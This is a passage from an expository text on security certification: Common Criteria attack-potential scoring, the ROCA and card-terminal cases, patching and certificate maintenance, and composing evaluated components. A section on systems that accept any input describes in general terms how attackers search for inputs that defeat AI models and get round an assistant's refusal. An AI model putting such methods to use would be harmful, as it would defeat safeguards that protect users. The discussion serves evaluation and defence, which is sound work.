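The chip is the same in all three columns. If an expert needs more than six months to discover the flaw, the product passes at every level, including VAN.5. Once the flaw is published, the product fails at VAN.4 and VAN.5, and once a program is available, it fails at every level.

### The paperclip

Finding ROCA took specialist mathematics, but evaluators can also miss simple attacks. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two of the most widely used card terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The terminal and the card exchanged the customer's PIN and card details unencrypted, and a criminal who intercepted both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad.

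The Ingenico terminal had a switch to detect opening, a mesh to detect drilling and a sealed processor. These measures protected the bank's keys fairly well, but the terminal also had an unprotected compartment for optional expansion cards, from which an attacker could use a bent paperclip to tap the line that carried the customer's data. The Dione terminal could be tapped with a needle. Drimer and colleagues bought the terminals online for less than $20 each, and with practice could attach the tap in minutes. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the consent of the shopkeeper and of the journalist whose card they used.

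Visa had approved both terminals. A terminal could meet its criteria in several ways, for example if a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000 per terminal or take more than ten hours to insert. On the Common Criteria scale, an attack by a proficient attacker with easy access and standard equipment scores 4 points. Taking a month to work out the attack adds up to 4 more, and a total of 8 is rated Basic.

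Drimer and colleagues partly blamed careless testing, but they also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could protect this connection, because a criminal might also slip a thin circuit board into the card slot. If they were right, the laboratories had to check a requirement that no such terminal could meet. Encrypting the PIN would have removed the need to protect the connection against PIN theft, but it required more expensive cards.

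### Who chooses the laboratory

The Ingenico terminal never received a Common Criteria certificate, although Patel and others cite it as a certified product. APACS, the British banks' trade association, approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. The banks could then describe the terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated". GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw certification in Britain, did not know about the evaluation.

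Drimer and colleagues nevertheless saw the case as evidence of a general problem. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will prefer the cheapest and least demanding one, which encourages laboratories to compete by lowering their standards. Government bodies license the laboratories, but Drimer and colleagues found no sign that any of these bodies had ever withdrawn a licence, and suspected that they feared undermining confidence in the system. Ross Anderson, one of the three, also writes in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that often one party pays for protection while another suffers if it fails. In this case, banks and shops chose the terminals, and banks often blamed customers for the fraud.

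GCHQ answered that certification bodies counter any race to the bottom by taking a direct part in maintaining the quality of each evaluation. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. It kept the terminals in use. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred the researchers to the other organisations. Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions, and Visa did not acknowledge their report.

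GCHQ's reply has some merit, because a terminal evaluated without government supervision is weak evidence about supervised certification. The case does show what can happen without supervision, even when the laboratory holds a licence from a national certification body. GCHQ also did not object to the words "Common Criteria Evaluated" on products that no certification body had checked, which made it hard for outsiders to tell them from certified products. ROCA did involve supervised certificates, but there is no evidence that lenient laboratories caused it.

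Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders for vulnerabilities, so that people other than the manufacturer's chosen laboratory would have a reason to attack the product and find what laboratories miss. For equipment that the public has to rely on, they wanted a mandatory reward of $10,000 for each vulnerability in an EAL3 product and $100,000 for each one in an EAL4 product.

Statistics from many products offer some support for vulnerability analysis. *sec-certs* compared certified products' VAN levels with their publicly recorded flaws, leaving out smart cards because public databases record so few of their flaws. Products at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between VAN level and average severity was −0.34, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one, while the correlation between VAN level and the number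 of flaws was only −0.08.

Stricter analysis may be catching the worst flaws, or the products that reach higher levels may be smaller and easier to secure. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether some laboratories are more lenient than others.

### Attacks on systems that accept any input

All of these attacks had a definite goal, such as obtaining a pass number or a private key, so an evaluator could recognise success. Evaluators face a harder search when a system accepts any text or image, and the meaning of their score is less clear.

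Evaluators at VAN.4 form hypotheses about flaws by going through the design evidence systematically, because a flaw in ordinary software usually corresponds to something in the design or the code. The code of a learned component contains few such clues, so the evaluator mostly has to try inputs. The 3/n bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches deliberately, and a program can do much of the searching by trying an input, measuring how close it came to succeeding, changing it slightly and trying again.

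Automated search changes what the factors measure, because an attacker needs less expertise when a program finds the vulnerabilities, and can shorten the elapsed time by using more computers. The Common Criteria note that people can substitute equipment for time, and that freely shared tools let unskilled attackers succeed. Evaluators are supposed to score the combination that requires the least from the attacker, but that combination may be different a year after the evaluation.

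It is hard for an AI model that anyone can download to score well on this scale. Attackers can study its public weights for as long as they like, so knowledge and opportunity both score 0. If an expert with a standard computer can eventually make the model violate a stated requirement, the attack must take more than two weeks for the model to pass VAN.2, more than two months for VAN.3, more than four months for VAN.4 and more than six months for VAN.5. A laboratory would have to spend a comparable effort, or have a good argument for stopping sooner, before it could credibly say that no faster attack exists. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access and watch for suspicious use, which may raise the score, but the certificate then depends partly on how well the provider does this.

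The ease of copying an attack is a separate problem. A criminal had to attach a wire to each card terminal, and an attacker using ROCA had to pay for the computation again for each new key. But an input that defeats one copy of a model will usually work on every identical copy, so once someone publishes it, anyone can use it with almost no effort or expense. Ordinary software has the same problem but is usually easier to repair.

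Evaluators add the effort of finding an attack to the effort of using it, so an attack that takes seven months to find and seconds to repeat can score the same as one that takes seven months every time. Reporting the two separately would be more informative. *RMF* (2024), a study of how to measure the risk of attacks on machine learning in self-driving vehicles, concluded that no single value could represent the attacker's effort. Its framework uses four values that people have to interpret individually. That is more realistic, but a laboratory would still need a rule for turning the four values into a pass or a fail.

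The ISO/IEC 25959 project will define an attack potential table for attacks on one kind of learned component, image recognition. Work began in September 2025, according to *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the project's page on the website of DIN, the German standards body. ISO says that people may use the table in other fields "where desired".

Image recognition is a sensible place to start because an evaluator can usually recognise a successful attack, such as a phone's camera identifying a stranger as its owner. The table will still have to account for large differences in opportunity. A thief holding a stolen phone may get only a few tries before it asks for a password, while someone trying to confuse a self-driving car could practise on a similar car for months. Extending the table to systems that write text or operate other software would take more than new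 point values, because evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as a successful attack.

People can sometimes use a system to cause harm without defeating any protection, so nothing counts as a successful attack. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to translate a letter and use the translation to defraud a pensioner. The assistant has done what it should, and an honest business might have sent it the same letter. The request took a layman a minute with ordinary access, so it would score 0, but evaluators have no attack to score unless a security requirement forbids the translation. A developer could add a requirement that the assistant refuse to help with fraud, and a laboratory could then rate the effort needed to get around the refusal. That rating would apply only to letters that the assistant can recognise as fraudulent.

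## Keeping a certificate valid when the product changes

A laboratory's verdict applies to the version it had when its search for attacks ended. Developers go on changing their products, often to repair weaknesses that the laboratory missed. They cannot simply carry the verdict over to the next version, because even a small change can have a large effect on security. In 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in iPhones and Macs caused by one accidentally repeated line of code. The extra line made the software skip part of its check on a website's identity, so an attacker on the same network could impersonate a bank. A correct verdict on the software before the line appeared would not have held for the next version.

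### The choice between patching and staying certified

Patel points out that when a developer releases a security patch, every owner of the certified product has to choose whether to install it. An owner can install the patch and run a version that no laboratory has examined, or stay on the certified version and keep a flaw that attackers can now read about. Canada's Cyber Centre chose the patch for the certified Cisco router.

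Installing the patch is the right choice for most owners, because publication of a flaw can make the evaluators' findings about how well the product resists attack false, as it did with ROCA. An owner who refuses the patch keeps the certificate but loses much of the protection it described.

The choice is harder for organisations that may buy only certified products, such as operators of US national security systems. An administrator who installs a patch there might break a purchasing rule. Developers also have a reason to delay patches that would take their product out of certification. *Keep the Certificate Alive* (2026), a workshop at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome that September, offered advice on handling patches "without creating a compliance freeze".

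Owners can also leave the evaluated configuration without installing anything. An administrator might allow an outdated encryption method for one old computer, or change a setting to trace a fault and forget to change it back. Nobody has the job of noticing this, and the certificate stays on the public list. Patel suggests giving products a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration, as cryptographic modules have done for years. Administrators would then know when the certificate had stopped applying, though the command would not extend it to a new version.

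### How many flaws come to light after certification

The most systematic evidence comes from *sec-certs*, for which researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected 5,356 certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) from the official Common Criteria portal. They then searched for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which records publicly known flaws and the product versions they affect.

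The certificates and the database often give the same product slightly different names, so the researchers wrote a program to match them. A match required the same manufacturer and the same first two parts of the version number. The program then compared the names by counting how many characters it had to insert or delete to turn one into the other. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

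The program found a database entry for 684 certificates, and 362 certificates had at least one known flaw. Outside smart cards, 59% of the matched flaws became public after the certification date and 41% before it. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at the university, repeats the figure in Zorz's (2026) interview, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. She adds that a buyer cannot learn from the certification document what people have found since, or whether the certificate is still active.

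The 59% is a share of flaws, not products. About 7% of all certificates had a matched flaw, but the program could find flaws only in the 13% of products it had located in the database, and about half of those products had one. The true share of affected products is therefore probably well above 7%. The 41% may be too high, because the program treated a flaw in version 5.1 as also affecting version 5.1.2, although the developer might have fixed it by then.

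EALs showed the same pattern as VAN levels, with a correlation of −0.02 with the number of flaws and −0.28 with their severity. Two requirements about how carefully the developer tracks versions and components had the strongest correlations with severity, at −0.35. This could be because orderly developers make fewer serious mistakes when they change a product but, as with the VAN levels, product size could also explain it.

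Schemes and developers rarely seem to end a certificate early because of a flaw. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which they took as a sign of early withdrawal, and only two of those products had a known flaw.

### The Ratings Maintenance Phase

The National Computer Security Center's early evaluations against the Orange Book took so long that a vendor had often replaced the rated version of its operating system by the time the rating appeared. In 1989 the center introduced the Ratings Maintenance Phase, which let vendors extend a rating to later versions. It was initially open to products in classes C1 to B1.

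The center trained some of the vendor's employees as security analysts. The vendor wrote a plan for controlling changes, and the analysts examined every change for its effect on security as the engineers made it. When the new version was ready, the analysts submitted a report to the center and defended it before a panel of government reviewers. If the panel accepted the report, the new version received the old version's rating.

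This was faster than a new evaluation because most of the evidence already existed when the vendor finished the new version. The analysts also knew the product better than an outside team would. But they worked for the company that wanted the rating, and the government saw mainly what they had written. The center accepted more dependence on the vendor so that ratings would apply to products people could still buy.

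### Assurance continuity

The Common Criteria countries published their own procedure in CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) and have revised it several times. The developer compares the changed version with the certified one and writes an impact analysis report. For each change, the report lists the affected evidence, such as design documents or test results, and gives the developer's conclusion about the effect on assurance. The national certification body reviews the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

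The payroll file server described earlier illustrates the difference. If its developer corrects spelling mistakes in the manual, the evaluators' evidence about the log-in still holds, so the change is minor. The certification body publishes a short maintenance report and adds the new version to the list that accompanies the certificate. It does not issue a new certificate, and the laboratory normally has nothing to do. If the developer rewrites the password check, the change is major. A laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse results for the unchanged parts.

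*Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024), from the Indian certification scheme IC3S, presents impact analysis as a way to avoid a detailed and costly re-evaluation. The saving depends on developers reporting honestly and certification bodies spotting harmful changes that look harmless. Outsiders cannot check either, because the full impact analysis is confidential.

The public maintenance reports give some reason for concern. *sec-certs* identified 25 that followed the discovery of a flaw in a certified product. In one case, the developer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another report, issued three years after certification, covered repairs for three flaws that were public before the product was certified. In several others, the developers argued that the flaw lay outside the target but gave their reasons only in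 the confidential analysis. These explanations may all have been correct, but customers could not check them.

Attackers can improve while a product stays the same, and neither a minor change nor a re-evaluation covers that case. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a later version of the procedure, therefore includes re-assessment, in which the laboratory examines the unchanged product again.

The US scheme, NIAP, tries to ensure that products have no serious known flaws when it lists them. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, the laboratory must search for known vulnerabilities no more than 30 days before the listing. Under rules from May 2025, a flaw generally blocks the listing only if the target uses the affected component, attackers can exploit the flaw remotely, and it causes one of a few serious kinds of failure, such as leaked passwords. If the vendor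 cannot repair the flaw in time, the laboratory can submit a plan with a timetable. NIAP also removes products from its list when their vendors stop issuing regular updates. These rules make the certified version safer on the day of listing, but when the next flaw appears, customers must again choose between the certified version and a patched one.

### Expiry dates and patches in the European scheme

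The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets more detailed rules for EUCC, the European Union's scheme for Common Criteria certificates. A certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. During the certificate's last nine months, the holder, usually the developer, can ask for a review. The laboratory that did the original evaluation then repeats the work that new kinds of attack might affect and reuses the rest.

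In the meantime, the holder must watch for flaws and analyse each one it learns about, scoring the attack where applicable. What follows depends on the result:

- If only an attacker stronger than the certificate covers could exploit the flaw, the certificate stands and the holder keeps monitoring the flaw.
- If a weaker attacker could exploit it and the holder can repair it, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
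- If nobody can repair it, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

The certification body can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days, and the holder must then tell its customers. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates every year to catch holders who do not report problems.

When the product changes, the procedure again starts with an impact analysis. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defined a change as minor if it "does not" harm the assurance expressed in the certificate and major if it "may" do so. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. The examples of major changes include any change to the target that resolves an exploitable vulnerability, so under the ordinary procedure the patches that customers need most urgently require a re-evaluation.

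To avoid this delay, a developer can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the original product. The laboratory checks that the developer has built the update mechanism as described and that it works. It also checks that changes to the parts open to patching cannot affect the security of the target. The holder may then release certain patches immediately, and has five working days to act:

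| Type of patch | What the holder does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the target | Reports it to the certification body | Nothing |
| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body decides on a new version |
| Repairs a confirmed flaw with critical effects | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | Certification work follows while customers already use the patch |

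This largely removes the conflict for critical flaws, because customers can install the patch under a procedure that the certificate already covers. But the five-day deadline applies only to the holder, and the annex sets none for the laboratory or the certification body. If a less serious flaw needs a major change, that change must go through the ordinary review, so customers could wait longer for an approved fix to a moderate flaw than to a critical one.

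### Evaluating how a manufacturer makes patches

Buyers can compare results from different laboratories only if the laboratories apply the same requirements to the patching procedure. ISO/IEC TS 9569, a technical specification published in November (ISO, 2023), adds assurance requirements for patch management to the Common Criteria. A laboratory applies them during the initial evaluation, when it examines the first version of the product and the manufacturer's processes for developing and releasing patches, but does not test patched versions.

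The laboratory evaluates the manufacturer's patch process in advance, so customers do not have to wait for an evaluation when a patch appears. But they get weaker evidence about the patched product. A manufacturer can review and test every patch, sign it to prevent tampering, and still release one with a mistake that its tests did not cover. Like any certification of how a developer works, evaluating the process makes such mistakes less likely but cannot show that a particular patch is free of them.

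### A model that changes every week

All these procedures require someone to determine which evidence a change affects. Engineers can often do this for ordinary software because they can see which lines they changed and which functions use them. It is much harder for a learned component. If a phone manufacturer retrains its face recognition every week on new photographs, nearly all the weights change slightly each time, and any of them may influence the answer for any face.

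Some weight changes can still count as minor. A developer can reorder the units within one layer of a neural network, together with their connections, and the network will calculate the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences. The file looks very different, but the developer can prove that the network behaves the same way. A new model can also fall outside the target. If the phone uses it only to sort holiday pictures, and the operating system keeps it away from the log-in, it affects the certificate no more than a new game would.

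Developers usually retrain a model to change its answers, however, and the model that unlocks the phone is part of the target. As an example of a minor change, the Commission gives one that does not affect the assurance evidence. The main evidence about a face recognition model is its test results, which came from the old weights. A cautious certification body would therefore have to treat every retraining as a major change until someone had tested the new model. A developer that released a retrained model every week would need 52 re-evaluations a year.

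Repeating the measurements is partly feasible. If the laboratory has stored its volunteers' photographs, it can run the new model on them overnight and calculate new error rates. However, at the FIDO Alliance's confidence level, about one in five models exactly at the error limit would pass, so if the manufacturer released 52 such models in a year and the laboratory recruited new volunteers each time, about ten would pass. If the laboratory reused the same volunteers, the manufacturer could gradually fit the model to them, even unintentionally.

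Small losses can also add up. Suppose the certification body accepts any model whose false accept rate is at most 2% higher, in relative terms, than the previous week's. After a year, the rate could be 1.02^52, or about 2.8, times the original. The laboratory can prevent this by comparing each model with the originally certified one.

The tests with fake faces take more work. The FIDO Alliance's programme involves 150 attempts with each of 14 types of fake, or 2,100 per model. For some attempts, a person has to hold a mask or photograph in front of the camera.

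The search for new attacks is the hardest part to repeat. Even at VAN.2, a downloadable model has to withstand an expert for more than two weeks. If the model changes weekly, a laboratory that spent two weeks searching would finish after the manufacturer had replaced it. Weekly changes might also hinder attackers, since an input that works against one version may fail against the next. But attackers can reuse the method that produced the input, so a manufacturer that wanted credit for the changes would have to show that the method stops working too.

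A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everybody at once, so its customers may not be able to stay on the certified version.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

*Evidence-Centric Certification Maintenance for Learning-Enabled Systems Under Continuous Change* (Lopez-Flores and Muñoz, 2025) proposes replacing occasional evaluations with a continuing cycle. The developer attaches each security claim to a dated set of evidence and records where the evidence came from. A map links every requirement to the protections that meet it, the files that implement them, the tests and the results. The parties write a policy that defines which changes are "material". When a material change occurs, the developer follows the links to find the affected evidence, renews it and repeats the relevant tests. Software helps organise the evidence and detect drift in the system's behaviour,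 but people make the decisions.

If a developer replaced the encryption library in a camera, the map would show which claims rely on the library, and the developer would repeat only the tests for those claims. An impact analysis report requires much the same information, but the developer has to assemble it for each change, whereas the map already exists.

The map is less useful for a retrained model, because nearly every claim about the model's behaviour depends on its weights. The developer would quickly learn that almost all the evidence is out of date, but would still have to replace it. The map would help more with changes around the model, such as a new input filter. Much also depends on the definition of "material". If too few changes count as material, harmful retraining would get through, and if too many do, the weekly re-evaluation would return.

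Lopez-Flores and Muñoz describe four use cases and a pilot on a small ESP32 microcontroller, covering encrypted connections and updates sent over the network. The pilot contains no learned component, so it does not yet show how well the idea works for one. They write that developers could extend it to learned components by adding records of the model and its data, and evidence about changes in the model's inputs.

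*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) addresses the same problem in safety engineering by expressing each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula that a computer can check. After a change, an engineer can query the whole safety argument and see which parts no longer hold. The paper's example is a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. This method would speed up checking considerably, but only for properties that someone has expressed as a measurement or formula.

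ETSI also treats change as normal. Its specification TS 104 008 bases conformity on recurring measurements of a live system, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a related problem with software that learns, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. Developers normally have to return to the agency before making a significant change. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application.

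The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, a developer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores that a new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. FDA reviewers examine the plan once. The developer can then release versions that follow the plan without another review, but needs a new review for changes outside it.

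The European scheme's "predetermined minor change" is the closest equivalent in security certification. A phone manufacturer could use it to agree in advance that it will retrain its face recognition only on new photographs, leaving the camera and the match threshold alone. The plan could set a maximum false accept rate, require comparison with the certified model and specify the tests with fake faces. The laboratory would still review each patch afterwards, whereas under the FDA's arrangement the manufacturer tests its own updates. Like the FDA's arrangement, the Ratings Maintenance Phase relied on the vendor's employees.

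This part of the FDA's method transfers fairly well to recognition errors, because a planned test can measure how often the model mistakes one stranger for another. It transfers less well to attacks. A well-chosen sample of patients can remain a fair test of a medical program for some time because patients do not search for scans that fool it. Attackers do search for ways to fool a model, and a method they invent after the tests are planned can defeat a model that passes every one.

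A security plan would therefore need rules that a medical plan often does not. The manufacturer could replay every known attack on each new model, pay outsiders to look for new attacks, and stop releases whenever one succeeded. These rules would keep the tests current, but the certification body still would not know how much effort the next unknown attack would take.

The FDA also reviews a change plan for a device with a stated medical purpose, and a change that gives the device a new purpose normally needs its own review. A general-purpose assistant has no such fixed purpose, so its developer cannot list in advance all the tasks on which retraining might make it less safe. The developer could still write a plan for the ordinary software around the model, such as the part that limits which files the assistant can open. Evaluators can test those limits as they test an operating system's permissions,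 and the results remain valid after retraining as long as the new weights cannot alter the limits.

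## Combining evaluated parts and assessing a whole system in use

A developer who certifies the limits around a model, but not the model itself, relies on the parts of a system being separately evaluable. Buyers rely on this too. A hospital may run a certified database on a certified operating system behind a certified firewall, although no laboratory has examined the three together. Even if each certificate is sound, the combination can have a weakness that none of the parts has.

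### Two machines that leak only when connected

Daryl McCullough examined this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). McCullough was interested in information flow, which is broader than permission to open files because someone who can't open a secret file may still be able to work out part of its contents from the system's public behaviour. A system is "deducibility secure" if nothing an ordinary user can see rules out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

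In a slightly simplified version of McCullough's example, two machines, A and B, handle secret messages. Each also sends secret dummy messages at random moments. At some point A gives a public signal to stop counting. Each machine then announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

Each machine is secure on its own. If A announces "odd", an ordinary user learns nothing about whether anyone sent A a secret message, because A's own dummies could have made the total odd either way. The same is true of B.

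Now suppose that an engineer connects the machines so that A's dummies go to B and B's go to A, while people outside send secret messages only to A. Each dummy adds one to both counts, because one machine sends it and the other receives it. Only the outside messages make the counts differ:

| Secret messages | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from outside to A | 3 | 0 |
| 4 dummies from A to B | 4 | 4 |
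| 1 dummy from B to A | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 (even) | 5 (odd) |

Whenever the two announcements differ, an ordinary user knows that an odd number of outside messages, and therefore at least one, reached A. If the machines repeat the count, a hostile program with access to secret files could use them to leak the files one bit at a time, sending one message for a 1 and none for a 0.

McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, secret input must make no difference to what ordinary users can see afterwards, even if those users' next input arrives immediately. Machine B fails this test because, if a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send a dummy that would hide it. A system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive, according to *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a report for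 the US Air Force by Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough.

### Which connections cause the trouble

The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its dummies somewhere other than A, they would affect B's count but not A's, and a difference between the announcements would reveal nothing about the outside messages. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, compared several security properties in this way, asking whether two systems with the same property keep it when joined:

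| Property | What it roughly requires | One-way connection | Two-way connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity could accompany any public activity | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Noninference | If all secret activity is removed from a possible history, the result is also a possible history | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret input could accompany any public activity | Keeps it | May lose it |

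Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition as long as there is no feedback. Most real systems have feedback; a browser and a website, for example, constantly respond to each other. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that the condition enforced by several programming tools, including Jif and the SPARK Examiner, can fail when two systems that satisfy it run in parallel.

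McLean points out that a single machine can also lose such a property between its design and its implementation. Suppose a programmer simplifies machine A so that it always sends dummies in pairs. The design allows any number of dummies, so A still complies with it. But an even number of dummies no longer hides anything, and "odd" now means that an odd number of secret messages came in. An evaluator who checked only that each of the machine's actions was permitted would find no fault.

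These results don't mean that most combinations leak. The properties are also imperfect guides even for one machine, because they cover only what is possible, not how likely it is. If A sent a dummy only once a year, "odd" would be strong evidence of a secret message, yet A would still count as deducibility secure.

The Orange Book ratings had a simpler version of the composition problem. US rules generally let a system rated B3 hold information from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but never Unclassified and Top Secret together. If an agency connected one system of each kind at the Secret level, both would obey the rule. But an attacker who broke into both could move Top Secret information down to Secret on one and then to Unclassified on the other. This would be harder than breaking into one system, but no evaluator had judged whether it was hard enough.

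### Layers are easier than neighbours

Evaluators at the National Computer Security Center needed a way to reuse results because vendors were submitting databases that ran on other companies' operating systems. A database vendor often couldn't supply evidence about an operating system that belonged to a competitor or supplier, and the center didn't want to evaluate the same operating system again for every database.

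Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report for the center, explains when reuse is justified. In a layered system, each layer enforces its own complete set of access rules and protects itself from everything above it. The operating system treats a database running on it as an untrusted program. The operating system's evaluators already allowed for programs that were as hostile as possible, so nothing the database does can change their findings. Evaluators can therefore assess the database separately and treat the operating system as if it were hardware.

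Parts that work side by side are harder to evaluate separately. One may check passwords, another may decide who can open a file, and a third may keep the audit log. None of them enforces the whole policy, and each needs correct information from the others, so evaluators have to examine every connection as well as every part. Tinto recommends starting with the policy for the whole system, giving each part its share, and then checking that the parts together enforce the whole policy. It makes no sense to connect unrelated parts and then ask what policy they enforce.

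Tinto admits that the argument is informal and relies largely on intuition. It also covers only access rules. Information can pass both ways between layers, so layering alone wouldn't have stopped the leak between A and B. Layering does guarantee that the lower layer keeps enforcing its own rules, which is enough for many products.

### Smart cards

A bank card or identity card usually contains the work of several companies. One makes the chip, another writes the operating software (the platform), and others write applications for payments, identification or public transport. Composite evaluation lets a laboratory evaluating one layer build on the results for the layer below.

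The first laboratory evaluates the chip. It attacks the hardware using methods such as measuring power use or firing a laser to make the processor skip an instruction. The chip maker then gives the platform developer a guide to using the chip securely. For example, the guide may require the software to check a PIN twice, so that one skipped instruction isn't enough to bypass the check. The second laboratory doesn't repeat the attacks on the bare chip. It receives a version of the first laboratory's technical report written for this purpose and concentrates on the platform and how it uses the chip.

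The 2024 draft of Part 5 of the Common Criteria standard, ISO/IEC (2024), sets out five checks for the second laboratory:

| What the laboratory checks | What this could mean for a card |
|---|---|
| The two Security Targets are consistent | The platform doesn't rely on a protection that the chip maker never claimed |
| The design follows the conditions attached to the lower layer | The software checks the PIN twice, as the guide requires |
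| The developer has integrated the layers correctly, and the delivery procedures match | The platform is installed on the certified version of the chip |
| The combined product works | The platform's encryption gives correct results on this chip |
| The combined product resists attack | A laser pulse doesn't get an attacker past the PIN check |

The last check is the most important because the laboratory attacks the finished combination. When the platform has its own certificate, the laboratory evaluating a payment application can repeat the process one layer up.

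Reusing evaluation results also spreads mistakes, as the ROCA flaw showed. Once a chip had passed evaluation, later laboratories had little reason to look for weaknesses in its key generation. A platform laboratory that relies on an old report may also assume protection that the chip no longer provides.

### Adding applications after the card is issued

Some cards accept new applications after delivery to the customer, so the laboratory can't examine every program in advance. Java Card, a widely used technology for such cards, deals with this in three steps.

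First, the developer checks the application with a bytecode verifier. Java Card applications consist of instructions for a simulated processor, and the verifier confirms that they use memory only in permitted ways. For example, an application must not take an ordinary number and use it as the address of another application's key. Because of Rice's theorem, the verifier checks only this narrow property and rejects any program it can't show to be acceptable.

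The card's issuer then controls loading. The card accepts an application only from someone who holds the right cryptographic keys, typically the bank or a company it has authorised. The issuer can also require a digital signature confirming that the application has passed verification.

Once the application is on the card, the platform keeps it apart from the others. A component called the firewall checks each attempt by one application to use another's data, and blocks it unless the owner of the data has explicitly shared it. The firewall is a small reference monitor, and a laboratory can test it without knowing which applications the bank will load later.

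The platform's certificate can therefore remain valid when the bank adds a transit ticket to a payment card, but it provides no assurance that the ticket application works or protects its own data. A customer who wants that assurance needs a composite evaluation of the ticket application. The payment application's certificate can also remain valid, as long as every later application passes the required checks.

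Many cards have too little memory to run a full verifier, so another computer verifies each application before it is loaded. The platform's Security Target therefore lists verification as an objective for the environment. If a bank loads an unverified application, the application may be able to get around the firewall and read the payment keys. This condition is still better than the cameras' isolated network, because it concerns one event that the issuer controls, and a signature can prove that the check took place.

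The method works partly because cards are small and have few entry points. Applications reach the platform through a fixed set of instructions and functions, and one organisation decides what to load. On a desktop computer, no single organisation makes that decision, and programs exchange data freely through files and the network. Even on a card, the assurance is weaker where applications share data. If a loyalty application requests the amount a customer spent from the payment application, the firewall can check that the owner allowed the request, but not whether the reply reveals more than it should.

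### Composition without the lower developer's help

Smart card companies are used to passing confidential reports to each other. In other industries, the developer of the lower component may not want to help. The Common Criteria have a separate set of composition requirements for this situation, with three packages, CAP-A, CAP-B and CAP-C.

ISO/IEC gives the reason for the composition packages in the same draft. A developer can evaluate a database and name a certified operating system as part of its environment, but this gives no formal assurance about how the two interact or whether combining them creates new weaknesses. Under the packages, the developer of the upper component describes exactly which functions of the lower one it relies on, and the laboratory tests those functions.

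| Package | Design information about the combination | Search for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| CAP-A | A description of the interfaces | A review, with no stated attacker |
| CAP-B | The main subsystems as well | The product must resist a Basic attacker |
| CAP-C | The individual modules as well | The product must resist an Enhanced-Basic attacker |

The scale for combined products stops at CAP-C, however strong the parts are, because evaluators with limited access to the lower component's design can't search thoroughly enough to support a higher claim. For example, if both parts have passed at VAN.5, the strictest level of vulnerability analysis, and someone finds an attack on the connection between them that is rated at 14 points, the combination can still pass at CAP-C. An attack with that rating requires more than Enhanced-Basic attack potential, which is all that CAP-C covers.

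This limit is justified, but it gives developers little reason to use the packages. A company would pay for another evaluation and receive a weaker result than the certificates it already had. Composite evaluation has no such limit because the lower component's developer and laboratory give the next laboratory the evidence it needs. The two methods differ mostly in how much evidence the companies are willing to share.

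### Deciding whether to use a system

Even a perfect evaluation of the combined products would leave out the people who run them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security assessment of operational systems* (2010), also known as TR 19791, lists some of the problems they can cause, such as installing patches badly or setting the wrong filtering rules on a firewall.

An operational system, as ISO/IEC defines it, includes staff and procedures as well as technology. To establish its security, the owner assesses the risks, reduces them with protections that evaluators check, and then seeks accreditation, in which a responsible official accepts whatever risk remains.

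Accreditation is the decision whether to use a system, given what evaluators have found about its security. Suppose a hospital's scanner has a known flaw that the manufacturer won't repair until spring. An evaluator can determine how hard the flaw is to exploit, but the accrediting official has to decide whether to keep scanning patients in the meantime, perhaps with the scanner disconnected from the network. More testing wouldn't settle this, because the official must weigh the danger of an attack against the harm of cancelled appointments.

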